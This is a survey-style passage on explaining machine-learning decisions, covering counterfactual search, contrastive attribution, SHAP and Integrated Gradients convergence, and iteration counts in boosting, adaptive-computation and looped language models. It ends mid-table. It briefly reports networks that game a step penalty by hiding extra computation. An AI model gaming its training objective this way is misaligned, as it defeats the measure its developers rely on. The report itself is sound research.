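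The relaxation makes explanations shorter but harder to compute. A strict sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added, so an algorithm can start with all the features and drop them one at a time. Under the relaxation, adding a feature can lower the probability of the decision. For an applicant with a job and a home but no guarantor, fixing the job gives a 75% chance of approval, but fixing both the job and the missing guarantor gives only 50%. A search that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop too early.

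Even for decision trees, finding a minimal probabilistic sufficient reason is NP-hard, while finding a minimal strict one takes polynomial time. Approximation doesn't help much in general. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that, for trees and networks with d features, it is NP-hard even to find a reason within a factor of nearly d of the smallest size, a guarantee hardly better than listing all the features.

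Linear models are an exception. Subercaseaux and colleagues rank the features by how much they support the decision, then use random samples to estimate how many of the top features are needed. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if the user accepts a small error in δ. It assumes that features are yes-or-no, independent, and equally likely to take either value, which isn't true of real applicants' features. It also already takes a lot of computation for 500 features at fairly ordinary settings.

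Bassan and colleagues found another exception by averaging over many inputs instead of explaining one. Adding features can't lower this average, so dropping them one at a time works, even for neural networks, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. But the result describes which features matter to the model in general, so it doesn't explain to an applicant why the model refused them.

### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

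People often use feature attributions to answer contrastive questions. For example, they take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would help. In one study of cancer trials, researchers took near-zero Shapley values, which SHAP computes, to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

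The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output over a baseline, which may be the training data or a single reference input. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to x.

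The theorem makes two further assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

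A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's income is 2. Under model A, the score is half the income. Under model B, the score equals the income up to 1.5 and 3 − income above that. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in both cases, and someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model the bank is using. Yet a slightly higher income would raise the score under A and lower it under B.

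Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, they can adjust the model far from the input until the method returns that score. They then treat the user's inference as a statistical test between two hypotheses, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of correct answers when each hypothesis is true. The theorem states that

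specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than a user could do by ignoring the model and tossing a coin. The same bound applies to the question of whether the model responds to a feature at all, so a score of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.

The worst case in a theorem might rarely occur in trained models, so the paper includes experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance.

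Some methods still work despite the theorem. Attributions are reliable for linear models, which are too simple to meet the second assumption. The gradient correctly describes sufficiently small changes. A user can also query the model repeatedly with changed inputs, which is guaranteed to work if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

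The theorem also does not show that attributions are false. A SHAP score correctly divides up the gap between an output and the average output, but it does not measure what would happen if the applicant earned more. A contrastive reason avoids this problem because it is defined as a statement about what happens when particular features change.

### What a proof guarantees

A proof that a set of features is a contrastive reason shows that some change to those features changes the model's output, but not how large the change must be. For the refused applicant in the earlier loan model, the minimal contrastive reasons are {income} and {debt}, without amounts. The amounts come from programs that search, often only approximately, for a nearby input that changes the output.

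The change may also be impossible. The definitions let features vary freely unless somebody adds constraints, so they allow a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. A contrastive reason may then depend on an applicant who could not exist, and a sufficient reason may need extra features just to rule out such applicants.

A prediction may also have too many correct contrastive reasons. On the German credit dataset, Ignatiev and colleagues found an average of 67 minimal contrastive reasons per prediction. The theorem gives no basis for choosing which one to tell an applicant.

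In another of their experiments, a boosted-tree model learned to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For one real 6, changing a single pixel, often near the edge of the image, was enough to make the model classify it as fake. This doesn't explain what makes a 6 look handwritten, but a developer would learn from it that the fakes tended to have a few grey pixels at the edges and that the model relied on them.

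## Algorithms that compute a contrastive answer

Counterfactual search looks for a modified version of the applicant that the model would approve. This shows how much the applicant's features would have to change, which a contrastive reason leaves out. Contrastive attribution leaves the applicant unchanged and scores how strongly each feature favours the decision over the alternative.

### Searching for the nearest approval

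Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into a standard optimisation problem. Given a model f, an input x and a desired output y′, their method looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises missing the desired output, d measures how far x′ is from x, and λ sets how much a miss matters. The algorithm solves the problem, then raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to y′. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input, the reverse of training, so the same optimisation software can do both.

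The loan applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, in units of €10,000, and a score of −1.0. Let f be the score z, let y′ be 0, and let d be the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared changes in the features. The shortest way to the approval boundary is to change the features in proportion to their weights, 0.8 for income and −1.0 for debt. Raising income by 0.8 and lowering debt by 1.0 would raise the score by 0.8² + 1.0² = 1.64. The applicant needs an increase of 1.0 to reach 0, so 1/1.64 ≈ 0.61 of that change is enough. The nearest approval therefore requires 0.8 × 0.61 ≈ 0.49 more income, or about €4,900, and 0.61 less debt, or about €6,100.

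The penalised objective doesn't quite reach that point, because near the boundary a small miss costs less than the extra distance. Its solution has the score

z = −1 / (1 + 1.64λ)

which is −0.38 for λ = 1 and −0.06 for λ = 10. Both are still refusals. An applicant who followed the advice for λ = 1 would earn €3,000 more, owe €3,800 less and receive a second rejection. Aiming slightly past the boundary solves the problem. With y′ = 0.1 and λ = 10, the search ends at a score of about +0.04.

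Neural networks have no such formula, so the software uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input slightly in the direction that reduces the objective fastest. On the loan model with λ = 10 and y′ = 0, a step size of 0.02 removes about 70% of the remaining distance at each step, so the search gets within 1% of its end point in 4 steps. With a step size of 0.002, the same search takes 64 steps. With 0.06, each step overshoots by more than the one before, and the search never converges. The refusal is the same in all three cases, so the number of steps is a property of the search rather than of the model's decision.

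The distance function also affects the answer. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies between people, and adding up the results. Using absolute changes favours altering few features, which makes the result easier to explain. If income and debt vary equally among the bank's applicants, the nearest approved application now has €10,000 less debt and the same income. If incomes vary twice as much as debts, it has €12,500 more income and the same debt. The model doesn't determine which of these is nearest, because it doesn't represent how hard it is for a person to earn more or owe less.

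### Changes that could really happen

A counterfactual can be close to the original input and still describe a person who could not exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. They then looked for the smallest changes that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. Exam scores vary far more than grade-point averages, so minimising squared Euclidean distance tended to change the grade-point averages. One counterfactual student had a grade-point average of 8.4 and another had −1.6. Dividing each change by the feature's spread kept all five grade-point averages between 2.6 and 3.5. The code for race, which was 0 for white students and 1 for black students, came out as −0.3 or 0.9 until they restricted it to 0 or 1.

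The problem is worse for images. Searching for the smallest change that alters an image classifier's output is also the standard way to fool the classifier, and it usually finds a pattern of changes too small for people to see. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether the changed input is possible matters at least as much as whether it is close to the original.

*Explanations Based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar et al., 2018) introduced pertinent negatives, which are things absent from the input whose addition would change the decision. For example, a stroke across the open top of a handwritten 4 can turn it into a 9, so the absence of that stroke helps to explain why a classifier chose 4 rather than 9. The paper's algorithm allows only additions and keeps them few and small. It also penalises changed images that an autoencoder reproduces badly. An autoencoder is a network that learns to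 compress and rebuild typical inputs, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike real ones.

Pertinent negatives need a clear meaning for "absent". In a drawing, a blank pixel can count as absent, but tables of personal data often have no equivalent. The loan applicant's debt would have to shrink, so a method that only adds things could identify missing income but not the debt.

Even a realistic counterfactual may be one that the applicant cannot act on. Nobody can become younger, and few people can raise their income at will. The usual remedy is to fix some features and limit the direction in which others may change. If the applicant's income is fixed, the search has to cut debt by the full €10,000. This raises the Euclidean distance from 0.78 to 1.0, but gives the applicant an answer they can use.

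### Trees that separate the fact from the foil

A decision tree makes such limits easy to apply, because each of its endpoints, or leaves, corresponds to a few conditions on the features. Van der Waa and colleagues used this in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018). Their algorithm works in five steps:

1. It generates inputs near the one to be explained.
2. It runs the black-box model on them and labels each output as "foil" or "not foil".
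3. It trains a small decision tree to predict those labels.
4. It finds the leaf that contains the actual input and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil.
5. It reports the conditions on which the two leaves differ.

A tree might learn that, among people similar to the loan applicant, the model approves those who owe no more than €10,000. The answer to "why refuse rather than approve?" is then "because you owe more than €10,000". Step 2 makes the answer specific to the questioner's foil. If a bank can also refer applicants to a manager, a tree for approval and a tree for referral would have different conditions. The tree is only a local approximation, though, and a new random sample in step 1 may produce different thresholds.

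*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) gives the user more control. It works on a decision tree, which can be the model itself or a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box. Each path through the tree is treated as a set of linear inequalities, and the user can add others, such as "age must not fall". The tool combines the inequalities for a path to the fact and a path to the foil with the user's own. It then discards combinations whose inequalities contradict each other and finds the nearest point in each remaining region.

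State and colleagues demonstrated the tool on the Adult Income dataset, with a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They asked what would change a 61-year-old man's prediction from low to high, keeping his race, sex and type of employer fixed and not allowing his age or education to fall. The tool returned two rules for the higher prediction: a capital gain between 5,095.5 and 5,316.5, or one above 7,055.5. A gain of 5,200 would therefore be enough, but a larger gain of 6,000 would not. A single counterfactual at 5,200 would not have revealed this oddity to the man or the developer.

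State and colleagues compared the tool with DiCE, a widely used program that generates several different counterfactuals for one decision. The black box was a boosted-tree model, and a surrogate tree three levels deep matched its predictions in 92.1% of cases. The table gives the distance from each person to the closest counterfactual, averaged over 100 people.

| Constraint | DiCE, closest of five | REASONX, three-level tree |
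|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.065 |
| Working hours fixed | 0.85 | 0.065 |
| Race and sex fixed | 0.53 | 0.067 |

DiCE's counterfactuals got closer when race and sex were held fixed. Removing options can't bring the nearest counterfactual closer, so DiCE was not finding it. DiCE is also designed to return varied counterfactuals, which partly explains the gap. But the REASONX figures measure the distance to the surrogate's boundary, and a point just across that boundary may still be on the wrong side of the black box's. Running the suggested input through the black box would show whether the decision changes. DiCE also returned counterfactuals for everyone, while REASONX did so for 96% of people, because the surrogate sometimes classifies the original person differently from the black box.

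If the user's constraints rule out every counterfactual, REASONX reports that it has no answer. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that explains such conflicts for optimisation software, such as a program that plans a student's degree. Suppose a student asks why the plan includes Cybersecurity rather than Computational Finance. The method adds the student's alternative as a requirement and searches for a plan at least as good as the recommended one. If no such plan exists, it extracts a minimal group of requirements that cannot all be met, and a language model describes the group in words.

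### Many counterfactuals for one decision

The refused applicant has infinitely many counterfactuals, because every combination of income and debt for which 0.8 × income − debt equals 1.4 is on the loan model's boundary. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, note that this is true of contrastive explanation in general and ask what would make one counterfactual better than another. The model does not determine this. For the census data, REASONX produced an average of 14.4 contrastive rules per person using a surrogate tree five levels deep.

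Wachter and colleagues see an advantage in the variety, because someone who can't act on one counterfactual may be able to act on another. Their algorithm starts from several random points, and the different places where the searches end provide a set of options. Random starts may still lead to near-copies, so State and colleagues choose the whole set together. For k counterfactuals x₁ to xₖ, they minimise

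(λ/k) Σᵢ d(x, xᵢ) − (1/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first part of the formula keeps the counterfactuals close to the original input, and the second spreads them apart. The weight λ sets how much closeness counts. Suppose the bank has already chosen to suggest cutting the debt to €10,000, λ is 0.5 and d adds up the absolute changes. A second option with an income of €31,000 and a debt of €10,800 gives a total of 0.42. An income of €42,500 with the debt unchanged gives −0.56. The algorithm picks the option with the lower total, which is the income of €42,500. That option differs more from the first suggestion, although it is slightly further from the applicant's original figures.

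When there are many valid counterfactuals, whoever chooses among them can also leave things out. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have been evidence that the predictions didn't depend on race, because it describes only one way to change the output. A bank could therefore give every applicant a correct counterfactual and never reveal that its model uses race.

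A correct counterfactual can also become wrong when the model is updated. State and colleagues split the census data in half and trained a tree on each half, to imitate a model before and after an update. The 61-year-old's nearest counterfactual under the first tree had a capital gain of 5,095.51, but the second tree required more than 5,119. The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to updates because, by construction, it only just crosses the boundary. A bank that expects to update its model could recommend a somewhat larger change than the minimum, but the advice would be harder to follow.

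### Attributing the gap between two outcomes

Contrastive attribution needs no search for a changed input. Imagine a larger bank model that can refuse an applicant, refer them to a manager or approve them. An attribution method splits each outcome's logit into contributions from income and debt:

| Outcome | Income | Debt | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Refer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
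| Approve | −1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

The model refuses, and an ordinary attribution for refusal gives debt twice as much importance as income. A contrastive attribution subtracts the foil's row from the fact's row. For "refuse rather than refer", income contributes 0.1 and debt 1.6, so debt mostly explains the choice. For "refuse rather than approve", income contributes 2.5 and debt 0.2, so income mostly explains it. Debt contributes little to the second contrast because it raises the logit for approval almost as much as the logit for refusal, perhaps because people with existing loans have a repayment record.

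After the subtraction, the scores are still attributions rather than counterfactuals. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to the gap between two logits as well as to a single logit, so if the scores came from SHAP or Integrated Gradients, the 2.5 for income would not guarantee that a higher income leads to approval.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to mistakes by language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It took the first wrong token as the fact and a correct alternative as the foil, then used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the difference between their logits among the tokens of the prompt. This method passes the difference backwards through the network, splitting it at each layer among the values that produced it.

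In one case the prompt forbade commas, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote a comma where "and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against the comma, but it did so only in a larger model with 4 billion parameters. Giving too little weight to a relevant word was the most common pattern in all four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming.

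Tan and colleagues applied the method only to failures in which replacing the wrong token with the foil put the model back on a correct path, and in which the model preferred the wrong token by a clear margin. Between 17% and 41% of failures met these conditions, depending on the benchmark, which left about 200 cases. A long chain of reasoning may go wrong gradually and have no single token to contrast. Many of the mathematical errors also remained unexplained after analysis. In one, the model had to continue "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1. Knowing which prompt tokens favoured the 0 does not explain how the multiplication went wrong. When attribution did work, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to change the model's choice. All the models had fewer than 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results extend to the largest current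 systems.

Jacovi and colleagues remove whatever the fact and the foil share before they attribute anything. Their *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) deals with text classifiers, whose last layer multiplies an internal list of numbers h by one set of weights for each class. The difference between two logits is

(w_fact − w_foil) · h

Only the part of h that points in the direction w_fact − w_foil affects the choice. Suppose the weights are (1, 2) for the fact and (1, 0) for the foil, and h is (3, 1). The logits are then 5 and 3. The first number in h adds 3 to both logits, so the difference of 2 comes entirely from the second. Jacovi and colleagues project h onto this direction, which removes the part that doesn't affect the choice. They then alter the input, for instance by removing highlighted words, and measure how much the projection changes.

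Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, attribute the gap between the fact's logit and the foil's to visual concepts, which are easier to interpret than pixels. For each class, an algorithm splits the network's internal activity on image crops into ten recurring patterns. People can see what a pattern represents by looking at the crops in which it is strongest. Integrated Gradients then scores how much each pattern contributes to the gap.

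One experiment used a network that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. One of the ten beagle patterns favoured foxhound, although an ordinary attribution would list it as evidence for beagle. Another was important for recognising beagles but raised both logits, so it did little to separate the two breeds. More of the patterns clearly favoured beagle over Rhodesian ridgeback, which may be why the network rarely confuses those two breeds.

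Visser and colleagues checked the scores by removing the two highest-ranked patterns and measuring the effect on the gap between the logits for 202 pairs of classes. Removing these patterns had more effect than removing random ones. For patterns that favour the foil, the contrastive ranking also did clearly better than the ordinary one. Because ten patterns can't reproduce the network's activity exactly, the researchers advise caution about the size of the scores and put more trust in their order and sign.

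### How long explanations take to settle

Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME approximate their scores, and stopping the computation too early can change them. Integrated Gradients takes the model's slope for each feature at m points on a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average slope by the change in the feature. For a linear model such as the loan formula, the slope never changes, so one point is enough. If a model's score is instead the square of income, and income goes from 0 to 2, the exact attribution is 4. Taking slopes at the end of each of m equal steps gives 4 + 4/m, which is 8 for one step, 4.4 for ten and 4.04 for a hundred.

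A standard bound, which *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) sets out, explains the pattern:

error ≤ L‖Δ‖² / (2m)

Here L is the limit on how quickly the slopes can change, and ‖Δ‖ is the length of the path. For the squared-income model, L is 2 and ‖Δ‖² is 4, so the bound is 4/m, which equals the error above. Researchers rarely know L for a neural network, so they find the number of steps by trial.

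The number of steps used varies widely. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 steps sufficient for an early image classifier and cited 300 as the upper limit given by the inventors of Integrated Gradients. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), a related method that scores paths through a network needed only 64. For the vast majority of images, its top paths at 64 steps overlapped by more than 90% with those at 512. Language models need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for a Qwen model, whose scores settled more slowly. The number can also vary within one model. *XU-RS* (2026) compared a prompt with 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five.

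A user can check whether the method took enough steps by adding up the attributions, since exact attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any shortfall equals the numerical error in the total. However, the total can be correct even when individual scores are wrong, because their errors can cancel out. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting models of the Earth system, therefore also doubles the number of steps and measures how closely the new scores correlate with the old ones.

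LIME fits its simple model to random variations of the input, so two runs can give different explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) points out that a user who sees different explanations cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model is unstable. How many variations LIME needs depends on the input. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to a model that classifies pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default of 5,000 variations, the explanations changed between runs. Using about 50,000 made them repeatable but increased the time per report from seconds to minutes. Images can be easier, because LIME divides them into a limited number of regions. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reran LIME ten times on each of 100 images. Agreement on the ranking of the top ten regions averaged 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings.

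Estimating this instability takes few reruns. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that, for LIME, SHAP and DiCE, its stability measure changed little with the number of runs, although five runs gave a misleading result on one dataset.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing some features with values from a comparison group and keeping the rest. Each set of kept features is a coalition. The loan example has two features, so there are four coalitions. The average applicant scores 0.3, the actual applicant scores −1.0, the actual applicant's income with average debt scores −0.5, and average income with the actual applicant's debt scores −0.2. These scores exactly reproduce the earlier contributions of −0.8 for income and −0.5 for debt. With 30 features there are more than a billion coalitions, so KernelSHAP takes a random sample of them and fits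 a weighted linear model to their scores.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 256 times as many samples reduce the error only 16-fold. They confirmed this with between 256 and 65,536 samples on a four-feature model whose exact values they could calculate. Adding, for every coalition drawn, the coalition of all the other features helps more than enlarging the sample. Mayer and Wüthrich show that the results are then exact for any model in which features interact at most in pairs, provided the sample is varied enough to give a unique solution.

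Leverage SHAP, from Musco and Witter's *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), changes which coalitions the algorithm draws. It picks a coalition size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. For n features, the number of model queries it needs grows roughly as n log n, and its error was about half that of the standard SHAP software. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derived sufficient sample sizes that grow as n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP, under conditions that include a limit on the model's outputs. These formulas leave out constant factors, so a bank can't use them to calculate how many queries to run.

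The usual number of samples is often too small to produce stable rankings. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that studies of text models typically use about 25, 200 or 2,000 samples. Even moderate agreement between the rankings from two runs, a correlation above 0.40, usually took thousands of model queries and about 33 seconds per text.

Even with more queries, SHAP explanations may vary between runs, because the comparison group is often a random sample too. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same models and people, drawing 100 new comparison rows each time. For one confident refusal on a German credit dataset, the top three features in one run were the size of the loan, the number of existing credits and the loan's duration. In another run they were savings, checking account and credit history. The credit data had 16 features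 and 65,536 coalitions, of which KernelSHAP used at most 1,024, so the sampling of coalitions and of comparison rows may both have contributed to the difference. An income dataset in the same study had only eight features and 256 coalitions. KernelSHAP could use them all, so any variation between its runs on that dataset must have come from the comparison rows.

Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the comparison group by the centres of a few clusters. Repeated runs then agreed more closely, but the scores now came from a comparison with a few artificial applicants rather than the bank's real ones, and they could differ sharply from scores based on the full training data.

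## Counting iterations in models that repeat a computation

The steps of a counterfactual search are part of the explanation method, not the model. Some of the model's own iterations, the training updates and boosting rounds, build the model and finish before a new applicant comes to the bank. Others happen while the model processes that applicant's case.

### Iterations that build the model

A neural network usually starts with random weights. In each training update, an algorithm works out how the error on a few examples would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

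The number of updates is the same for every applicant, but the network's predictions stop changing at different times for different cases. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) defines the "iteration learned" as the update from which the network's prediction for a case never changes again. Finding it requires a record of the predictions throughout training, which a bank that buys a finished model is unlikely to have.

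Longer training can also make some decisions worse. In one experiment, Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the training images random labels. The network at first tended to classify these images by what they showed, and only later learned the random labels. Developers guard against this with early stopping. They set some examples aside, measure the error on them during training, and stop when that error no longer falls.

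Boosting is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the bank has records of six past borrowers, with amounts in units of €10,000.

| Income | Debt | Outcome | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Defaulted | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | Defaulted | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | Repaid | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | Repaid | +1 |
| 5 | 2 | Defaulted | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | Repaid | +1 |

Every borrower starts with a score of 0. In each round, the algorithm finds the one-question tree that best fits the remaining errors and adds its output to the scores. In round 1, the best question is whether income is above 2.5. Both borrowers below that line defaulted, so the tree gives them −1. Three of the four above it repaid, so the tree gives all four the average, +0.5. The largest remaining error is for the borrower with a debt of 2, whose score is +0.5 and whose target is −1, so the best question in round 2 is whether debt is above 1.5. The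 tree gives −1.5 to anyone above that line and +0.3 to everyone else.

A new applicant has income 3 and debt 2. After round 1 of training, the bank's model gives the application a score of +0.5, which means approval. After round 2 the score is −1.0, which means refusal. The scores after the next three rounds are −0.85, −1.0 and −0.985, which are also refusals, so round 2 is the decision iteration.

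The number depends heavily on a setting called the learning rate, the fraction of each tree's output that the algorithm adds. The example uses a rate of 1, but developers usually choose a much smaller one. Lowering the rate to 0.1 with the same six borrowers makes the applicant no harder to judge, but the applicant's score first falls below zero in round 7. It rises above zero in round 8 and falls below it for good in round 9.

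Once training is over, a computer can add up the trees' outputs in any order, so the rounds don't describe a process of deliberation about the applicant. The running score after round 2 is the score a two-round model would have given. The rounds do help with explanation in one way, because each contains a rule people can read, and the round that changed this applicant's outcome used a rule about debt.

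### Models that learn when to stop

Most neural networks do the same amount of computation for every input. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a way for a network to learn how many steps each input needs. The method works with recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves. At each step, an added halting unit outputs a number between 0 and 1. The network stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99.

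Suppose the halting unit outputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the network stops after three steps. Its answer is an average of the three steps' outputs, with weights 0.3, 0.5 and the remaining 0.2. If the outputs for approval are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.51. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network approves, although the outputs of its last two steps were both below the cut-off.

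Training adds a penalty for each step, because otherwise the network would run for as long as it could. Graves tested the method on parity, which means deciding whether a string of up to 64 digits contains an odd number of ones. A network without adaptive steps was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive steps and a low enough penalty, the average error was below 5%.

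The iteration count does not always measure the work that produced the answer. When Graves penalised the expected number of steps instead of the total, the networks learned to put nearly all the halting probability on the first step but continue computing. They made the last step's output so large that it dominated the average, so they avoided most of the penalty while still using the extra steps.

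*PonderNet* (2021) redefined the halting unit's output as the chance of stopping at the current step if the network has not stopped already. With the same three outputs (0.3, 0.5 and 0.4), the chance of stopping is 0.3 at step 1, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 at step 2 and 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14 at step 3, which leaves a 0.21 chance of continuing. Many later models stop when the cumulative chance passes a threshold. This network would stop after two steps with a threshold of 0.5 and continue past the third with a threshold of 0.9.

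Early exit can work without a halting unit. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and software can stop at an intermediate layer if the prediction there is confident enough. One common test is whether the gap between the two highest logits exceeds a threshold. Early exit is awkward in an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, because later tokens need stored results from every layer for earlier tokens. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) explains that the software must recompute or approximate the skipped results. Looped models largely avoid this problem because they reuse the same layers and can share stored results between loops.

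### Running to a fixed point

*Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) replaced the stack of layers with a single function f that a computer applies repeatedly to its own output. The model's answer comes from the fixed point z*, the internal state that f leaves unchanged for an input x:

z* = f(z*, x)

Suppose z is a single number, f for one applicant is 0.5z + 1, and the bank approves if z is at least 1.2. Starting from 0, z becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the fixed point, 2. It passes 1.2 at step 2 and stays above it, so step 2 is the decision iteration.

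The software can't determine that in advance. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes stopping when the change from one step to the next falls below a chosen tolerance. In the example, a tolerance of 0.1 takes 5 steps and a tolerance of 0.001 takes 11. Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, would reach 2 in a single step. All three counts are correct for the same decision, so a report of "11 iterations" means little unless it also gives the solver and the tolerance.

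A loose tolerance can also change the decision. If f is 0.9z + 0.2, the fixed point is still 2, but the state approaches it more slowly. With a tolerance of 0.1, the software stops after 8 steps, when z is about 1.14, and the bank refuses an applicant it would have approved at the fixed point.

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of steps depends on both the architecture and the difficulty of the input. For some inputs, the computation may never converge. Sato's *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) points out that standard versions of these models are not guaranteed to converge for every input. Restructuring the model to guarantee convergence made it up to 4.75 times faster on a set of small images, with slightly lower accuracy.

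### Reading a decision from the middle of a network

An ordinary transformer without early exit sends every token through all its layers, so the number of layers it ran says nothing about a particular case. Researchers have instead asked how early the final answer becomes visible inside the network. Baldock and colleagues did this for image classifiers with a measure called prediction depth:

1. After each layer, find the 30 training images whose internal representations are closest to that of the image in question.
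2. Take the most common class among those 30 images as that layer's prediction.
3. Find the earliest layer from which these predictions all match the network's final answer.

Cases that settled in later layers also tended to settle later in training, and the network was less often right about them. But some unseen images settled in early layers on a class that was nearly always wrong, often because they looked like something else, as a bird in flight can look like an aeroplane. In another group of 100 images, the network was right about only 25, while the prediction from its fourth layer was right about 98. A user could not have picked out those 100 in advance, because identifying them also required training networks on the same images with their correct labels.

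For language models, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's final output weights W to the state h after an intermediate layer:

logits = W · norm(h)

Here norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before its output. The result can mislead, because an intermediate layer may store information in a form that the output weights were not trained to use. The tuned lens, a later method, therefore learns a correction for each layer that brings that layer's predictions as close as possible to the final ones.

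Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four language models. The top guesses in the first layers were mostly common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer but only 33% of the final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early guesses. Words such as "the" and "of" became the top guess in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did.

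### What happens inside looped language models

A looped language model runs one block of layers several times for each token. Each loop ends at the point from which the model normally produces its output, so researchers can read a prediction after every loop without a separate lens. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues did this for eight models from four families in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). Four are from the Ouro family, which comes in two sizes, each with a "Thinking" version tuned for reasoning.

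Ouro and a model called LoopUS receive the prompt once, and later loops access it only through the state the previous loop produced. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo start from random numbers and receive the prompt again in every loop.

Olszowiec and colleagues first measured whether the internal state settles. They counted a token as settled if the state's last few changes were, on average, less than a quarter as large as its first few. By this measure, 98–100% of tokens settled in LoopUS and in the models that receive the prompt again. In the larger base Ouro model, 93–96% settled, but in the smaller one only 10–19% did, and its state was still changing substantially when the run ended.

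A model's state can keep changing while its answer stays the same. The next table shows when the top choice for each generated token became final. The ranges cover four sets of prompts: competition mathematics, school word problems, simple arithmetic, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

| Model | Loops run | Tokens decided after one loop | Loops until 90% were decided |
|---|---|---|---|
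| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 70–85% | 2–5 |
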